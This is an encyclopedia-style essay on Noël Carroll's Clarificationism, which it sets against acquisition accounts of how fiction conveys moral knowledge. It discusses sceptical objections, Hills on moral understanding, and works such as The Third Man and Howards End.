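# Clarificationism and acquisition accounts of the moral value of fiction

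## The dispute and the terms it uses

Clarificationism is a view in the philosophy of art about what people learn morally from novels, plays and films. Noël Carroll, the American philosopher who proposed it, thinks that fiction typically deepens the moral understanding readers already have rather than giving them new moral propositions. Other philosophers think that readers gain moral knowledge they lacked before, whether a belief, an experience, a way of seeing or a concept. These philosophers disagree a good deal among themselves, but "acquisition accounts" is a convenient name for all their views.

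William Styron's 1967 novel *The Confessions of Nat Turner*, about the leader of an 1831 slave rebellion in Virginia, illustrates the difference. A reader might learn from it, as Harold suggests in *Literary Cognitivism*, that a slaveholder's kindness can be cruel. Carroll would start with the reader's moral stock, meaning the moral beliefs, concepts and emotional dispositions she had before she met the story. She already believed that slavery was wrong, knew what cruelty was, and knew that people can be gentle with things they own. Reading the novel led her to put these together for the first time. Her beliefs are much the same as before, but they are better connected, and she can do more with them.

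A defender of an acquisition account would describe the same reader differently. Before reading the book, she would have said that a master's kindness was, as far as it went, good for the people he owned. Now she thinks the kindness was part of the injury. This is a new belief, and she may also have gained some sense of what that kindness was like for the people who received it. Both descriptions sound plausible, and it is not obvious what fact about the reader would make one right and the other wrong.

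Carroll and his rivals are all literary cognitivists, who think that people can gain knowledge or understanding from literature. Cognitivists usually have fictional narratives in mind, above all psychologically realistic ones, and they need only hold that some works are sources of knowledge, as Young (2021) points out in *Art and knowledge*. Köppe and Langkau judge that cognitivism now seems to have more proponents than opponents among philosophers, so the dispute over clarification is largely between cognitivists.

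Harold divides the allies differently. "Strong" cognitivists think literature can be the basis of knowledge that could be stated in a true sentence, while "weak" cognitivists think readers mainly gain knowledge of some other kind. This distinction does not determine which side of the present dispute someone is on, because a reader might already have, or might lack, either kind of knowledge. Harold counts Carroll in both camps, as a weak cognitivist in a 2002 article and a strong one in a 2011 essay.

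A related debate, which involves many of the same names and examples, is about whether a work's moral merits and flaws make it better or worse as art. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethical Criticism of Art* lists the possible answers as never, sometimes and always. Carroll answers "sometimes", a position he calls moderate moralism. Some definitions combine the two questions. Slugan (2024), in *What Counts as (Evidence of) Narrow Aesthetic Cognitivism*, quotes a definition by the philosopher Berys Gaut that includes both the claim that art can give people non-trivial knowledge and the claim that this partly determines its value as art. But a person can accept the first claim and reject the second, and Clarificationism and the acquisition accounts disagree only about the first.

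### Kinds of moral knowledge

"Knowing" covers several states, and a reader can gain one without the others. The table separates five of them, using the difference between kindness and condescension as the example throughout. The example comes from *Moral Testimony* (Hills 2013), which uses it to contrast knowing that one should be kind with knowing how to be kind.

| Kind | What it is | Moral example |
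|---|---|---|
| Propositional knowledge | Knowing that something is the case | Knowing that one should be kind and not patronising |
| Conceptual knowledge | Knowing what a concept covers and the conditions for applying it | Knowing which offers of help count as patronising |
| Know-how | Being able to do something | Knowing how to help a proud neighbour without patronising him |
| Acquaintance | Knowing something through experiencing it | Knowing what it is like to receive patronising help |
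| Moral understanding | Grasping why something is right or wrong, and being able to apply that grasp to new cases | Seeing why patronising help is wrong, and spotting the same wrong in a doctor who discusses a patient only with his wife |

Hills borrows from the philosopher Karen Jones the example of Peter, who sincerely opposes sexism. Peter can recognize flagrant cases, and he can sometimes see that a subtler case is sexist once somebody explains it, but he is bad at applying the word to the next subtle case. He has the propositional knowledge that sexism is wrong but lacks much of the conceptual knowledge, and so lacks the ability to act well on what he believes.

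Much of the later argument depends on moral understanding, which Hills treats as understanding why some moral proposition is true. If *p* is the proposition and *q* is the reason it is true, a person who understands why *p* judges that *p* and that *q* is why, and in the right circumstances can do six things. She can follow someone else's explanation of why *p* and explain it in her own words. She can conclude that *p* (or probably *p*) from the information that *q*, and supply *q* when she learns only that *p*. She can also do these last two things for a similar but not identical pair, *p′* and *q′*.

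Hills's requirement about the neighbouring pair separates understanding from knowing why. Suppose that *p* is "it was wrong of Anna to read her brother's letters" and *q* is "they were private and he had not agreed to it". A trustworthy adult can tell a child both things. If the child believes the adult, she knows that Anna acted wrongly and why. She may still have no idea what to think about Anna listening at her brother's bedroom door. If so, by Hills's standard she does not yet understand why reading the letters was wrong, although she knows every fact the adult could offer about them.

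Hills adds that people seldom gain understanding by taking someone's word. They develop the abilities through practice, much as they learn to swim. The abilities matter partly because they let a person judge further cases correctly, and partly because they enable what Hills calls morally worthy action, which is doing the right thing for the right reasons. A shopkeeper who gives correct change only because someone told him it is right acts rightly, but in Hills's view his action has no moral worth. This account helps the case for fiction's moral value, since a long novel gives readers many cases to practise on even if it contains no moral information they could not have found elsewhere.

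Many philosophers, as Hills concedes, take understanding why to be the same as knowing why. Sliwa (2017), in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, argues that moral understanding is the ability to know right from wrong, and that Hills's list of abilities is too narrow, in part because it leaves no room for the importance of first-hand experience. Clarificationism needs it to be possible for a reader's understanding to grow without her learning new moral truths, and Hills's account allows this. On Sliwa's account, a reader whose understanding has grown is better able to know right from wrong, so it is harder to describe her gain without mentioning new knowledge.

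Hills's definition of understanding is better for stating the dispute than Carroll's, which is less neutral. *Reflective Equilibrium, Art and Moral Knowledge* (Baccarini 2010) quotes a 1998 essay in which Carroll calls understanding "the activity of refining what we already know". This wording would make Clarificationism true of every gain in understanding by definition, since nobody could gain understanding of a moral matter she previously knew nothing about. Hills's definition leaves open whether Clarificationism is true, because it allows that a person might come to know that *p* and to understand why *p* at the same moment, from the same story.

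Both sides also assume that moral knowledge exists, which some philosophers deny. Expressivists, for example, think that moral claims express attitudes or plans and do not describe anything. Harold argues that a version of literary cognitivism could survive expressivism, because Styron's reader would gain new motivations, integrate them with her existing ones, and care about different things afterwards. One could still ask whether the novel refined her attitudes or gave her new ones, so the dispute would continue, but about attitudes instead of knowledge.

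### Three sceptical arguments

Carroll's 2002 article, "The Wheel of Virtue", begins with three arguments against the idea that anyone learns from art. Carroll rejects them, but both his own view and its rivals developed in response to such objections. Baccarini restates the three arguments with new examples.

The banality argument is that readers already hold the beliefs they could take from fiction. A critic might say that Dostoevsky's *Crime and Punishment* conveys the belief that murder is wrong, but nobody needs the novel to learn that. A stronger part of the argument is that readers must already have the belief to follow the book. Someone who saw nothing wrong with murder could hardly make sense of what the murderer Raskolnikov goes through. Baccarini makes the same point about *Der Untergang*, the film about Hitler's last days. Viewers must already know something about what the Nazis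 believed and the suffering they caused, and must know that racial discrimination is wrong.

The no-justification argument starts from the fact that knowledge needs evidence. Scientists and courts ask for evidence before they accept a statement, and novelists do not provide any. J. M. Coetzee's *Disgrace* describes South Africa after apartheid, and the description may be accurate, but a reader cannot tell from the novel alone. The philosopher Jerome Stolnitz made a similar complaint in 1992. He proposed that the lesson of *Pride and Prejudice* is that stubborn pride and ignorant prejudice keep attractive people apart. Ravasio explains in *What is the Connection Between Art and Morality?* that Stolnitz was unimpressed because nothing about Elizabeth Bennet and Mr Darcy entitles a reader to apply this lesson with any confidence to other couples.

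According to the no-argument argument, artists do not argue for the beliefs their works contain, and critics do not ask them to, which suggests that truth is not among the aims of art. The behaviour of critics gives this some support. Peter Lamarque and Stein Haugom Olsen, whose position Harold describes, observe that a reader of *Lolita* may follow the theme of self-delusion through the whole novel without considering whether self-delusion is a necessary part of human relationships. In their view, a reader who investigated that question would no longer be treating the book as literature. Stolnitz noticed that readers admire both W. E. Henley's poem "Invictus", whose speaker is master of his fate, and Greek tragedies in which nobody controls theirs. If readers took these as rival claims about the world, they would feel obliged to choose between them.

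A reply to one of the last two objections may not answer the other, though the two are easily confused. Evidence consists of facts that bear on whether a claim is true. An argument is reasoning towards a claim, and its premises may be things the audience already accepts. Philosophers often argue about promises or justice without reporting new facts. So a defender of fiction could grant that novels contain no evidence and still look for arguments in them. Carroll does roughly this when he compares novels with philosophers' thought experiments.

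### The dilemma

Together the objections create a dilemma for the view that readers learn morals from stories. If a reader already knew the moral, she has not learned it from the story. If she did not know it, she needs some reason to believe it, and an invented story gives her none, since the author could as easily have invented events that pointed the other way.

The second case lacks what philosophers call warrant, which is whatever makes a true belief knowledge rather than a lucky guess. *Nat Turner* shows that the worry is practical. Styron, a white author, imagined the mind of an enslaved black man from a thin historical record written by slaveholders. In 1968 ten black writers published a volume of replies, and Harold takes seriously the possibility that reading the novel corrupts a person's understanding of American slavery. A reader without independent knowledge of the history cannot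 tell whether she is learning something or picking up a mistake.

The force of each objection depends on how one words the moral. "Murder is wrong" is banal, and every reader of *Crime and Punishment* already knew it. "A man who kills because he thinks himself above ordinary morality will find that he cannot live with it" is not banal, but it may well be false, and Raskolnikov's collapse is no evidence for it because Dostoevsky invented him. A more specific lesson is less likely to be one that readers already knew, but it needs more support. Sceptics can therefore switch between a vague wording and a precise one as suits them, and a cognitivist must either find a wording that answers both objections or deny that the value of reading lies in such lessons.

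Clarificationists answer the half of the dilemma about readers who already know the moral. They accept that these readers learn no new moral proposition but deny that they therefore gain nothing. Jones's Peter, for example, knows that sexism is wrong, and for him that sentence is as banal as any in Dostoevsky, yet he has a great deal left to grasp about what it covers. If reading novels made him better at recognising sexism, he would have gained something morally important. The demand for warrant is also less of a problem for clarificationists, since whatever justified Peter's belief before he read a novel still justifies it afterwards. However, he would presumably also start to believe that particular men are sexist, and it is awkward for clarificationists that those beliefs would be new. Baccarini, who otherwise sides with Carroll, declines to say whether clarification yields new propositions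 as well as better understanding.

Defenders of acquisition accounts respond to the other half of the sceptics' challenge, which concerns readers who do not yet know the moral. Some look for warrant outside the text. Peter Kivy, for instance, thinks that a serious reader treats a novel's claims as hypotheses and tests them against her own experience in the days and weeks around the reading. Others say that the sceptics are considering the wrong kind of knowledge. On their view, readers acquire a concept, a way of seeing, or acquaintance with a situation, none of which a novelist could prove or would need to. This helps with the demand for argument but leaves the problem of warrant, because a reader can be wrong about what an experience is like just as she can be wrong about a fact. Some critics of Styron made this point when they argued that white readers might finish the novel falsely convinced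 that they now knew what it had been like to be a slave in Virginia.

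## Carroll's account: fiction puts to work what readers already know

No storyteller can describe everything, so readers have to fill in much of a story's world themselves. Carroll builds his theory on this fact, which Pogozelski (2016) illustrates with two examples in a dissertation on his work. If a novelist writes that a man visited his cousin in another city in 1785, readers assume he went by horse or carriage, depending on his rank, not by car. If a character loses someone she loves, the novelist need not explain why she is miserable, because readers expect grief and would want an explanation if she showed none.

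Readers supply moral beliefs in the same way. Readers of *Crime and Punishment*, for example, bring the belief that murder is wrong. They also bring feelings, such as indignation at a bully, and without them they would soon lose track of why the other characters behave as they do. Carroll argues that people who have to use their moral beliefs and feelings to follow a story may get better at using them, whereas the sceptic concludes that such readers have nothing left to learn. Lamarque (2021), in *Literary Form and Ethical Content*, quotes Carroll's remark that reading a novel is "itself generally a moral activity".

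According to Carroll, fiction improves readers' understanding. Carroll's 1998 essay *Art, Narrative, and Moral Understanding* defines understanding, in a passage Baccarini quotes, as a "capacity to manipulate what we know", to apply it appropriately, and to recognise how its parts connect. Someone might sincerely believe that people should get their due and yet have no idea who is owed what in a family quarrel over a will. By Carroll's definition, she knows the principle but does not understand it well. She could come to understand it much better without adopting any new principles.

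Carroll's disagreement with the sceptic is therefore largely about education. Pogozelski describes a later essay in which Carroll compares two replies to the sceptic. Philosophers who appeal to acquaintance argue that the sceptic defines knowledge too narrowly. Carroll sides with those, including Martha Nussbaum, who argue that the sceptic defines education too narrowly. Swimming lessons, for example, are education, even though someone who completes them may be unable to state any proposition that she did not know before.

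### Applying principles to cases

Many people accept that they should not treat others merely as means to their own ends, but the principle is so abstract that it can be hard to see where it applies. In Jane Austen's *Emma*, Emma Woodhouse talks her friend Harriet into refusing a farmer who loves her and steers her towards the vicar instead. Emma is fond of Harriet and thinks she is helping, so her meddling does not look much like using someone. In *Art and the Moral Realm*, a chapter from 2004, Carroll suggests that readers who come to see what is wrong with her meddling get better at making comparable judgments in life, even about cases that Austen never imagined. They already accepted the principle, and the judging they do as they read educates them.

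Carroll also thinks that novels train readers to notice the details on which such judgments depend. When David Copperfield's schoolfriend Steerforth first appears, the reader detects, with some help from Dickens, a callous manipulator beneath the charm. Nearly everyone knows that charming people can be manipulative, but it is harder to tell which ones are. Carroll compares the reader to a batter who becomes more adaptable by facing many different pitchers. Berger and Alfano (2016), in *Virtue, Situationism, and the Cognitive Value of Art*, offer a similar example from Spenser's *The Faerie Queene*, where readers who follow Sir Guyon through a whole book gain a detailed picture of temperance. Stolnitz reduced *Pride and Prejudice* to one dull lesson about stubborn pride, but the novel looks more useful if, as Pogozelski says, its readers learn to tell acceptable kinds of pride from objectionable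 ones.

Lamarque doubts that any of this is practice for life. According to *Exploring Transmission* (Vidmar Jovanović 2025), Lamarque thinks that the judgments people make about characters only seem moral, and really help them appreciate the work as art. One of his examples is a scene in Edith Wharton's *The House of Mirth*. Lily Bart has visited a single man's flat without a chaperone. As she leaves, she meets a charwoman and, afraid of gossip, is rude to her. The philosopher Eileen John takes the scene to show that people are never free from moral concerns. Lamarque thinks it is symbolic and introduces the theme of Lily's social fall.

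John and Lamarque could both be right about the scene. To see it as a sign of Lily's fall, a reader has to notice that Lily was rude and understand what she was afraid of, which seems to take the same ability as meeting Lily on a real staircase would. But it does not follow that using this ability on novels improves it elsewhere. Vidmar Jovanović thinks readers can benefit when they recognise some feature of a character's situation in their own. Few readers live as idly as Lily, but people still use gossip and isolation to ruin one another.

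Carroll himself supplies a further reason for doubt. Some philosophers think that imagining ourselves in a character's place prepares us for situations we haven't yet faced. Carroll objects, as Pogozelski reports, that a narrator can tell readers what every character thinks and wants, which nobody can do for them in life. This objection seems to count somewhat against his own claim about practice too. A reader who sees through Steerforth with Dickens's help may not see through a charming new colleague. Novelists who leave more for the reader to work out would presumably provide better practice.

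### Connecting beliefs held apart

People can hold two beliefs for years without noticing what follows from them. Carroll's example of a work that helps them notice is Lorraine Hansberry's 1959 play *A Raisin in the Sun*. The Youngers, a black family in Chicago, make a down payment on a house in a white neighbourhood, and a representative of the residents offers them money to stay away. A white playgoer at an early performance might believe that everyone deserves equal treatment and would agree, if asked, that this includes black people. Yet she has never noticed anything wrong with the fact that only white families live on her street. As she watches the Youngers quarrel about money and make plans for their children, much as her own family does, she finally puts the two beliefs together.

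Carroll's 2004 chapter describes the same process in readers of *The Women's Room*, a feminist novel by Marilyn French. They know that all persons should be treated equitably and that women are treated differently from men, but they have not seen that the second fact violates the principle. French portrays the harm to one woman whose hopes and needs are much like the readers' own, and they come to see her plight as a case of unequal treatment. Carroll calls this a "gestalt shift" in their grasp of what they already know. He does not think the novel taught them the principle, because they already had it.

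A play can help the playgoer connect these beliefs where a friend's three-line argument over dinner might not. People often have an interest in keeping such beliefs apart, and it is easy to assent to an argument and forget it by the next morning. Carroll stresses that French encourages readers to care about her heroine. Similarly, someone who cares about the Youngers has to keep both beliefs in mind for a whole evening, while wanting the conclusion to be true. Whether the playgoer's conclusion about her own street is new knowledge is a separate and harder question.

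### Reclassifying familiar facts

In Anne Richardson Roiphe's novel *Up the Sandbox*, a housewife's fantasies alternate with her everyday life. As Baccarini explains, Carroll thinks this juxtaposition leads readers to compare her life with her husband's, and to see an injustice in what they had taken to be culturally normal. They need not learn any new facts about marriage to do this, because a reader in 1970 already knew who stayed at home with the children.

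Hansberry's playgoer already had a principle against unequal treatment but failed to draw a conclusion from it. Roiphe's reader may not have realised there was a moral question to consider, because "he goes to work and she looks after the children" sounded like a complete and morally neutral description. The two failures often occur together, and *The Women's Room* could illustrate either.

Jones's Peter, who opposes sexism but misses its subtler cases, needs reclassification. A novel that led him to see a familiar office custom as sexist would give him another case to compare with later ones. But a novel could also mislead him, since a skilful novelist could use the same technique of placing one life beside another to make a fair custom look sinister.

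### Seeing how much depends on a belief

Carroll also compares readers to people who appreciate a chess move. A beginner can check that a move is legal and may even follow an explanation of why it is good, but a strong player sees at once how it protects the king, opens a line for the rook and spoils the opponent's plan. In the passage Baccarini quotes, Carroll says that audiences can come to appreciate a moral belief in this way. They may already have known that it followed from their other beliefs, but now they see how deeply it is embedded among them, and the connected beliefs become "more vivid and compelling" as well.

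*Othello* illustrates Carroll's comparison. Everyone in the audience already believes that lying is wrong. Iago's lies destroy a marriage, a friendship and an officer's career, and make it impossible for Othello to judge anybody fairly. A spectator may realise how many of the things she values depend on people telling the truth. Her belief that lying is wrong becomes more vivid because she sees how it connects to those things, so Carroll can count the change as a gain in understanding. A photograph of a weeping child might move her just as much without showing her any such connections.

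In the 2004 chapter Carroll makes a more modest claim, that art can remind people of simple moral truths they have forgotten or pushed out of mind. Everyone knows that there are poor and oppressed people and that this places some responsibility on the rest of us, but it is easy to forget. Carroll credits activist theatre groups such as the San Francisco Mime Troupe with bringing it back to people's attention.

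Some of the benefits on Carroll's 2004 list are harder to describe as clarification. He says Toni Morrison's *Beloved* lets readers see that a mother who escaped slavery had compelling reasons for killing her child, an act they might otherwise have condemned out of hand. He also thinks novels such as Joyce's *A Portrait of the Artist as a Young Man* help readers acquire a knack for seeing their lives as unified stories. A defender of an acquisition account could reasonably count both as cases of acquisition.

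### Better and worse works

Carroll begins the 1998 essay by observing that people call some works morally good and others vicious or pernicious, and that with many works the question does not arise. On his theory, a work is morally good to the extent that it improves moral cognition and morally defective to the extent that it distorts it. If Austen had encouraged readers to think Harriet lucky to have a cleverer woman manage her life, *Emma* would have made them worse at applying the principle it now helps them apply.

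The standard does not depend much on a work's message, so a story with an unobjectionable moral can still do badly by it. Taylor (2009), in *Art, Education, and Witness*, discusses a possible example. *The Last King of Scotland* follows a Scottish doctor who becomes personal physician to Idi Amin, the dictator of Uganda. Nobody could come away thinking well of Amin, but Taylor complains that the film portrays him as a madman, when he had risen through the British Empire's African forces, built political alliances and run a country for almost a decade. Taylor thinks viewers accept the portrait easily because they have seen the irrational black tyrant on screen so many times. If that is right, they judge Amin correctly but leave with a worse understanding of tyranny. Taylor still finds such films useful, since a viewer can ask herself why the portrait seemed so natural.

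A greater difficulty for Carroll is that readers' moral beliefs may already be bad. D. W. Griffith's *The Birth of a Nation* (1915) glorifies the Ku Klux Klan. Vidmar Jovanović points out that the conviction that racism is wrong helps present-day viewers resist a film's racist attitudes, but that Griffith's intended audience lacked this conviction. The film put to work what that audience already believed and felt, and it probably made their beliefs more vivid and better connected. So Carroll cannot say that a story improves moral understanding whenever it has these effects. He has to add that the beliefs are true, or at least that the story does not lead people further from the truth.

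This is a reasonable addition. A mathematics teacher who makes a false theorem seem obvious has taught a bad lesson, even if the theorem fits with her pupils' other mistakes. Berger and Alfano note that clarificationists assume that the moral content they attribute to art is true. But this assumption means that we cannot tell whether a work clarifies or confuses just by looking at its effects on readers' minds. Two critics with different moral views will grade the same novel differently even if they agree about those effects.

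### Recalibrated feelings: the dispute over *Philadelphia*

Taylor agrees with Carroll's theory as far as it goes but finds it too intellectual. People's concepts can be so bound up with their feelings that clarifying the concepts leaves the feelings unchanged. A man may be able to explain exactly what racial discrimination is and still clutch his bag when a black stranger sits down beside him. In Taylor's view, a lifetime of cultural training makes him react before he thinks.

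Carroll's 1998 theory covers what readers can already feel as well as what they know. In the 2004 chapter, he follows Aristotle in holding that people can learn to feel the right emotion towards the right objects and with the right intensity. Works of art give them practice at this, and can extend their sympathy to people they would otherwise ignore. But this does not yet explain how a story could change the feelings of someone who starts out hostile.

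In a 2013 essay, "Fiction, Film, and Family", which Vidmar Jovanović summarises, Carroll offers an explanation using *Philadelphia* (1993), a film about Andrew Beckett, a gay lawyer with AIDS who sues the firm that dismissed him. Many viewers in the 1990s disliked gay men but felt warmly about families. The film shows Andrew as a much-loved member of a close family, so these viewers start to feel towards him as they do towards other family men. Carroll calls this recalibration. They can then adopt the same attitude towards gay men outside the cinema. As in the rest of Clarificationism, viewers already have the warm feelings, and the film directs them towards a new object.

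Ted Nannicelli, a philosopher of film, objects that this gets the source of Andrew's worth wrong. Gay people deserve respect because they are human beings, whether or not their families love them. Andrew would have deserved just as much respect if the screenwriter had made his parents disown him, but on Carroll's account viewers would then have had no reason to change their minds. In *Clarifying Moral Understanding*, Nannicelli (2023) still credits Clarificationism with helping to show how films can clarify moral knowledge and recalibrate emotions, but he follows Hills in holding that moral understanding also requires knowing why a moral claim is true.

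Hills's test shows how serious the objection is. Suppose a viewer now believes that Andrew deserves respect because he is a loving son and brother. If she understood why he deserves respect, she should be able to handle a similar case, such as that of a gay man whose parents threw him out when he was seventeen. But her reason does not apply to him. She has reached the right conclusion about Andrew, and may have the right feelings, without understanding why the conclusion is true.

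Vidmar Jovanović concedes that the film may lead viewers to a false belief about where gay people's worth comes from, but replies that they can still learn other things from it. Many gay people are expelled from their families. *Philadelphia* showed parents that they could respond with love and support instead, at a time when the stigma was at its height and not all of them had considered doing so. This is a good defence of the film but a weaker one of Carroll, because he was explaining how viewers come to respect gay men in general, while Vidmar Jovanović describes what a parent might learn about how to treat a gay son. A parent who had never considered responding with love and support also seems to have gained something new.

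Carroll could answer Nannicelli more directly by distinguishing what causes viewers to respect Andrew from what justifies their respect. Most of them already believed that human beings deserve respect, but prejudice kept them from applying the belief to gay men. The family scenes may have weakened that prejudice without becoming viewers' reason for respecting him, much as the Youngers' domestic quarrels help Hansberry's audience apply a principle unrelated to quarrelling. Some viewers probably changed in this way and others in the way that worries Nannicelli. The two groups would differ in how they felt afterwards about gay men without supportive families. It might take more than one film to produce the better result, and Nannicelli himself expects the influence of screen stories to be cumulative.

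### From knowing to acknowledging

The philosopher John Gibson also starts from readers who already know what a story could tell them. In the article "Between Truth and Triviality" (2003), and later in *Fiction and the Weave of Life*, he grants for the sake of argument that literature gives people no new knowledge in the traditional sense, but thinks it can still change how they relate to what they know. He explains this with a distinction from Stanley Cavell between knowing and acknowledging. I can know that you are in pain and carry on reading my newspaper, but to acknowledge your pain, I have to respond to it as something that makes a claim on me. Gibson suggests that literature can turn knowledge into acknowledgment by presenting suffering, jealousy and the like as parts of particular human lives, so that readers see what they amount to in those lives.

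Gibson's view covers a case that Carroll's mechanisms seem to miss. Suppose that Hansberry's playgoer had connected her two beliefs long before she went to the theatre. She could have said that keeping black families off her street was unjust, and she could have recognised the same injustice in any other town, but it did not bother her. She had no principle left to apply, no beliefs to connect and nothing to reclassify, yet her grasp of the matter was plainly incomplete. Carroll might say that the play made her belief more vivid or recalibrated her feelings. Gibson would say that she had known about the injustice without acknowledging it.

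This makes it less clear that she gains a kind of understanding from the play, since she may have understood the injustice all along and only now begun to care. Gibson thinks that caring in the right way is part of fully grasping what an injustice is. If he is right, it is also harder to tell whether a play has succeeded, because a response in the theatre may not last. A playgoer who wept for the Youngers but later signed a petition to keep a black family off her street would have acknowledged little of the injustice.

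## Carroll's argument from literary thought experiments

In "The Wheel of Virtue" (2002), Carroll compares stories with the thought experiments philosophers use in their arguments. He is answering the objection that readers only rehearse what they already believe and gain no knowledge, which a sceptic could raise while accepting most of what he says about clarification.

One of the oldest of these cases is in Plato's *Republic*. Cephalus seems to think that justice is telling the truth and giving back what one owes. Socrates asks him to imagine that a friend lends him weapons, goes mad and then wants them back. Cephalus agrees that it would not be just to return them, so the definition fails. Socrates doesn't need evidence that such a friend ever existed, because a definition of justice has to fit every possible case, including invented ones.

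Philosophers call these cases thought experiments. In outline, Carroll's argument about them runs as follows.

1. Philosophers gain knowledge, including moral knowledge, from thought experiments.
2. Thought experiments are invented, give no evidence that anything happened, and rely on beliefs and concepts that their audience already has.
3. Some works of fiction have the same structure as thought experiments and do the same job.
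4. So if the banality, no-justification and no-argument objections showed that nobody learns from these works, they would also show that nobody learns from thought experiments.
5. But people do learn from thought experiments, by premise 1.
6. So the three objections do not show that nobody learns from these works.

Carroll's conclusion applies only to works that resemble thought experiments closely enough. His argument removes three objections, but it does not show that any particular novel has taught anyone anything.

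Someone could reject the first premise. People's verdicts on invented cases sometimes change with the wording or the order of the cases, and some philosophers distrust the whole method for that reason. But a sceptic who rejected the premise in order to deny that readers learn from literature would also have to give up a good deal of moral philosophy. The third premise is easier to doubt, and most of the objections to Carroll concern it.

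### Arguments that readers complete

An enthymeme is an argument with an unstated premise. If a neighbour says "She can't be at home, her car's gone", the listener supplies the premise that she normally goes out by car. Socrates' case also depends on its audience, since it would have no force against Cephalus if he did not already think it wrong to arm a madman. According to Carroll, some fictions are arguments of this kind. The author describes what the characters do, and the reader supplies the verdict on them and often the principle behind it.

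This is Carroll's answer to the no-argument objection. A sceptic who searches a novel for premises and a conclusion will find few, because readers do much of the reasoning themselves. They may do it without noticing, as the neighbour's listener does. A critic who explains why an author put two characters side by side is often spelling out a step that other readers took silently.

The reply to the no-justification objection is that Carroll's argument concerns conceptual knowledge, such as knowing what counts as justice. Nobody can learn from *Disgrace* alone what South Africa was like after apartheid, but the argument does not imply that they can. Baccarini gives a good example from *Born on the Fourth of July*, a film about an American who volunteers for the Vietnam War and later protests against it. The film can help viewers see that patriotism is a concern for whether one's country acts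 well, and does not require blind support. To judge this, viewers have to consider whether they would call the protester a patriot. Their warrant comes from their own grasp of the word, and statistics about veterans would not settle the question.

Carroll can then answer the banality objection too. Every reader of the *Republic* already knows that one should not arm a madman, a belief as banal as "murder is wrong". How that belief bears on the definition of justice is less obvious, and Cephalus had not noticed it even in old age. Carroll compares such readers' experience to the geometry lesson in Plato's *Meno*, where Socrates' questions draw the answer out of a boy who has never studied geometry.

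The last two replies seem to conflict, because readers who have had the warrant all along would seem to have had the knowledge all along too. But native English speakers can tell at once that "a red big car" is wrong, though few could state the rule for adjective order. A speaker who works out the rule by trying phrases on herself learns something, though her only evidence is judgments she could have made at any time. Carroll needs moral concepts to work the same way, so that people can apply them fairly well before they can say how they do it.

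### *The Third Man* and Forster's maxim

In a 1938 essay, the novelist E. M. Forster wrote that he hated the idea of causes. If he had to choose between betraying his country and betraying his friend, he hoped he would have the guts to betray his country. Carroll treats *The Third Man*, the 1949 film that Carol Reed directed from Graham Greene's script, as a counterexample to this view.

Holly Martins, an American who writes pulp westerns, arrives in occupied Vienna to take a job with his old friend Harry Lime. He hears that Lime has died, and later discovers that Lime faked the death to escape the police. Lime has been diluting stolen penicillin and selling it. Calloway, a British major, asks Martins to lure Lime into a trap. Martins agrees, backs out, and agrees again after Calloway shows him a hospital ward full of children harmed by the diluted drug. The police chase Lime into the sewers,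 where Martins shoots him.

As an argument, the film tests the principle that one should never betray a friend for the sake of one's country or any other cause. Martins can betray a friend who will otherwise go on harming children, and most viewers will conclude, without a character having to say so, that he is right to do it. If they are right, the principle is false, because a single exception is enough to refute a principle that allows none. The exception can be invented, as it was in Socrates' argument.

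The film does not fit Forster's remark perfectly. Martins is an American helping the British police in Austria, so he is hardly choosing his country over his friend. The film tests Forster's broader preference for friends over causes, and someone who held only the narrow maxim about country and friend could agree that Lime had to be stopped. Forster was also expressing a hope about himself, not a rule for everyone, so a film can refute his remark only if Carroll reads it as a general principle.

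Some viewers will not supply the verdict. Anna, Lime's lover, knows about the penicillin and still refuses to help the police, and in the final shot she walks past Martins without looking at him. A viewer might side with her. Another might think that Martins was right but that his friendship with Lime gave him a real reason to let Lime go, which is why the choice is so painful to watch. That viewer ends up with a better principle than "friends first" or "justice first", namely that friendship gives people strong reasons, but serious harm to others can outweigh them.

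A viewer who came to the cinema believing Forster's maxim can therefore either give it up or keep it and conclude that Martins was a traitor. Baccarini connects Carroll's theory with reflective equilibrium, the method of adjusting judgments about cases, moral principles and background beliefs until they cohere. This method doesn't require her to trust her verdict over her principle. She has to ask which she is surer of, and after seeing the hospital ward she will probably be surer of her verdict about Lime.

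### *Howards End* as a virtue wheel

*The Third Man* uses one hard choice to test a principle. Carroll thinks other works investigate a virtue through a cast of characters who vary systematically in how well or badly they show it, which he calls a virtue wheel. Allegories have similar casts, but label each character's position. *Literary Form and Ethical Content* mentions the characters in *The Pilgrim's Progress* called Faithful, Obstinate and Hypocrisy, whose names tell readers how to judge them. In a realistic novel, readers have to work out the positions from what the characters do.

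Carroll's example is Forster's *Howards End* (1910). Margaret and Helen Schlegel and their brother Tibby live on inherited money and care about books and music. Henry Wilcox and his son Charles are businessmen. The families become entangled with each other and with Leonard Bast, a poor clerk whom the sisters try to help, and Margaret marries Henry after his first wife dies. The table classifies five of the characters by practicality and by imagination, meaning the ability to enter into other people's lives.

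| Character | Imagination | Practicality | An episode that shows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margaret | Strong | Strong | Reminds Helen that without men like the Wilcoxes there would be no trains or ships to carry literary people about |
| Helen | Strong | Weak | Brings Leonard and his wife to a Wilcox wedding to demand justice for them, then leaves with their return tickets |
| Tibby | Weak, though he is highly cultivated | Weak | Follows Beethoven's Fifth in the score while Helen hears heroes and goblins |
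| Henry | Weak | Strong | Passes on a tip that leads Leonard to leave a safe job, and denies any responsibility when Leonard is ruined |
| Charles | Almost none | Strong in small matters | Attacks Leonard with the flat of a sword, and goes to prison when Leonard dies |

Readers can get a good deal out of comparing these characters in pairs. Margaret and Helen have the same parents, similar educations and equal incomes, and both feel for Leonard. They differ mainly in practicality. Helen's concern for the Basts is sincere, yet they have to pawn some jewellery to get home from the wedding. A reader who thinks Helen has let them down has already judged that imagination is not enough for virtue.

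Henry shows that practicality is not enough either. He once had an affair with Leonard's wife, and Margaret has forgiven him for it. When Helen becomes pregnant by Leonard, Margaret asks Henry to let Helen spend one night at Howards End, the family's country house, and he refuses. Though intelligent, he cannot see that his case resembles Helen's. Charles has the same blindness and less self-control, which makes it harder to attribute Henry's failure to the quirks of one elderly widower.

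Tibby has as much culture as his sisters but takes very little interest in anybody. Without him, a reader might suppose that the Schlegels' good quality is their culture. His example shows that the quality Helen has and Henry lacks must be something else, and the best candidate is the ability to imagine what other people's lives are like.

Margaret comes closest to having both qualities, and she uses each to improve the other. A guide by the study website Mantex gives the novel's motto as "Only connect" and quotes the passage in which Margaret hopes to join "the prose and the passion". The conceptual result is that good character requires both imagination and practicality. Helen is kind and Henry is capable, but a reader who has followed them both will hesitate to call either simply good, and will be able to explain why.

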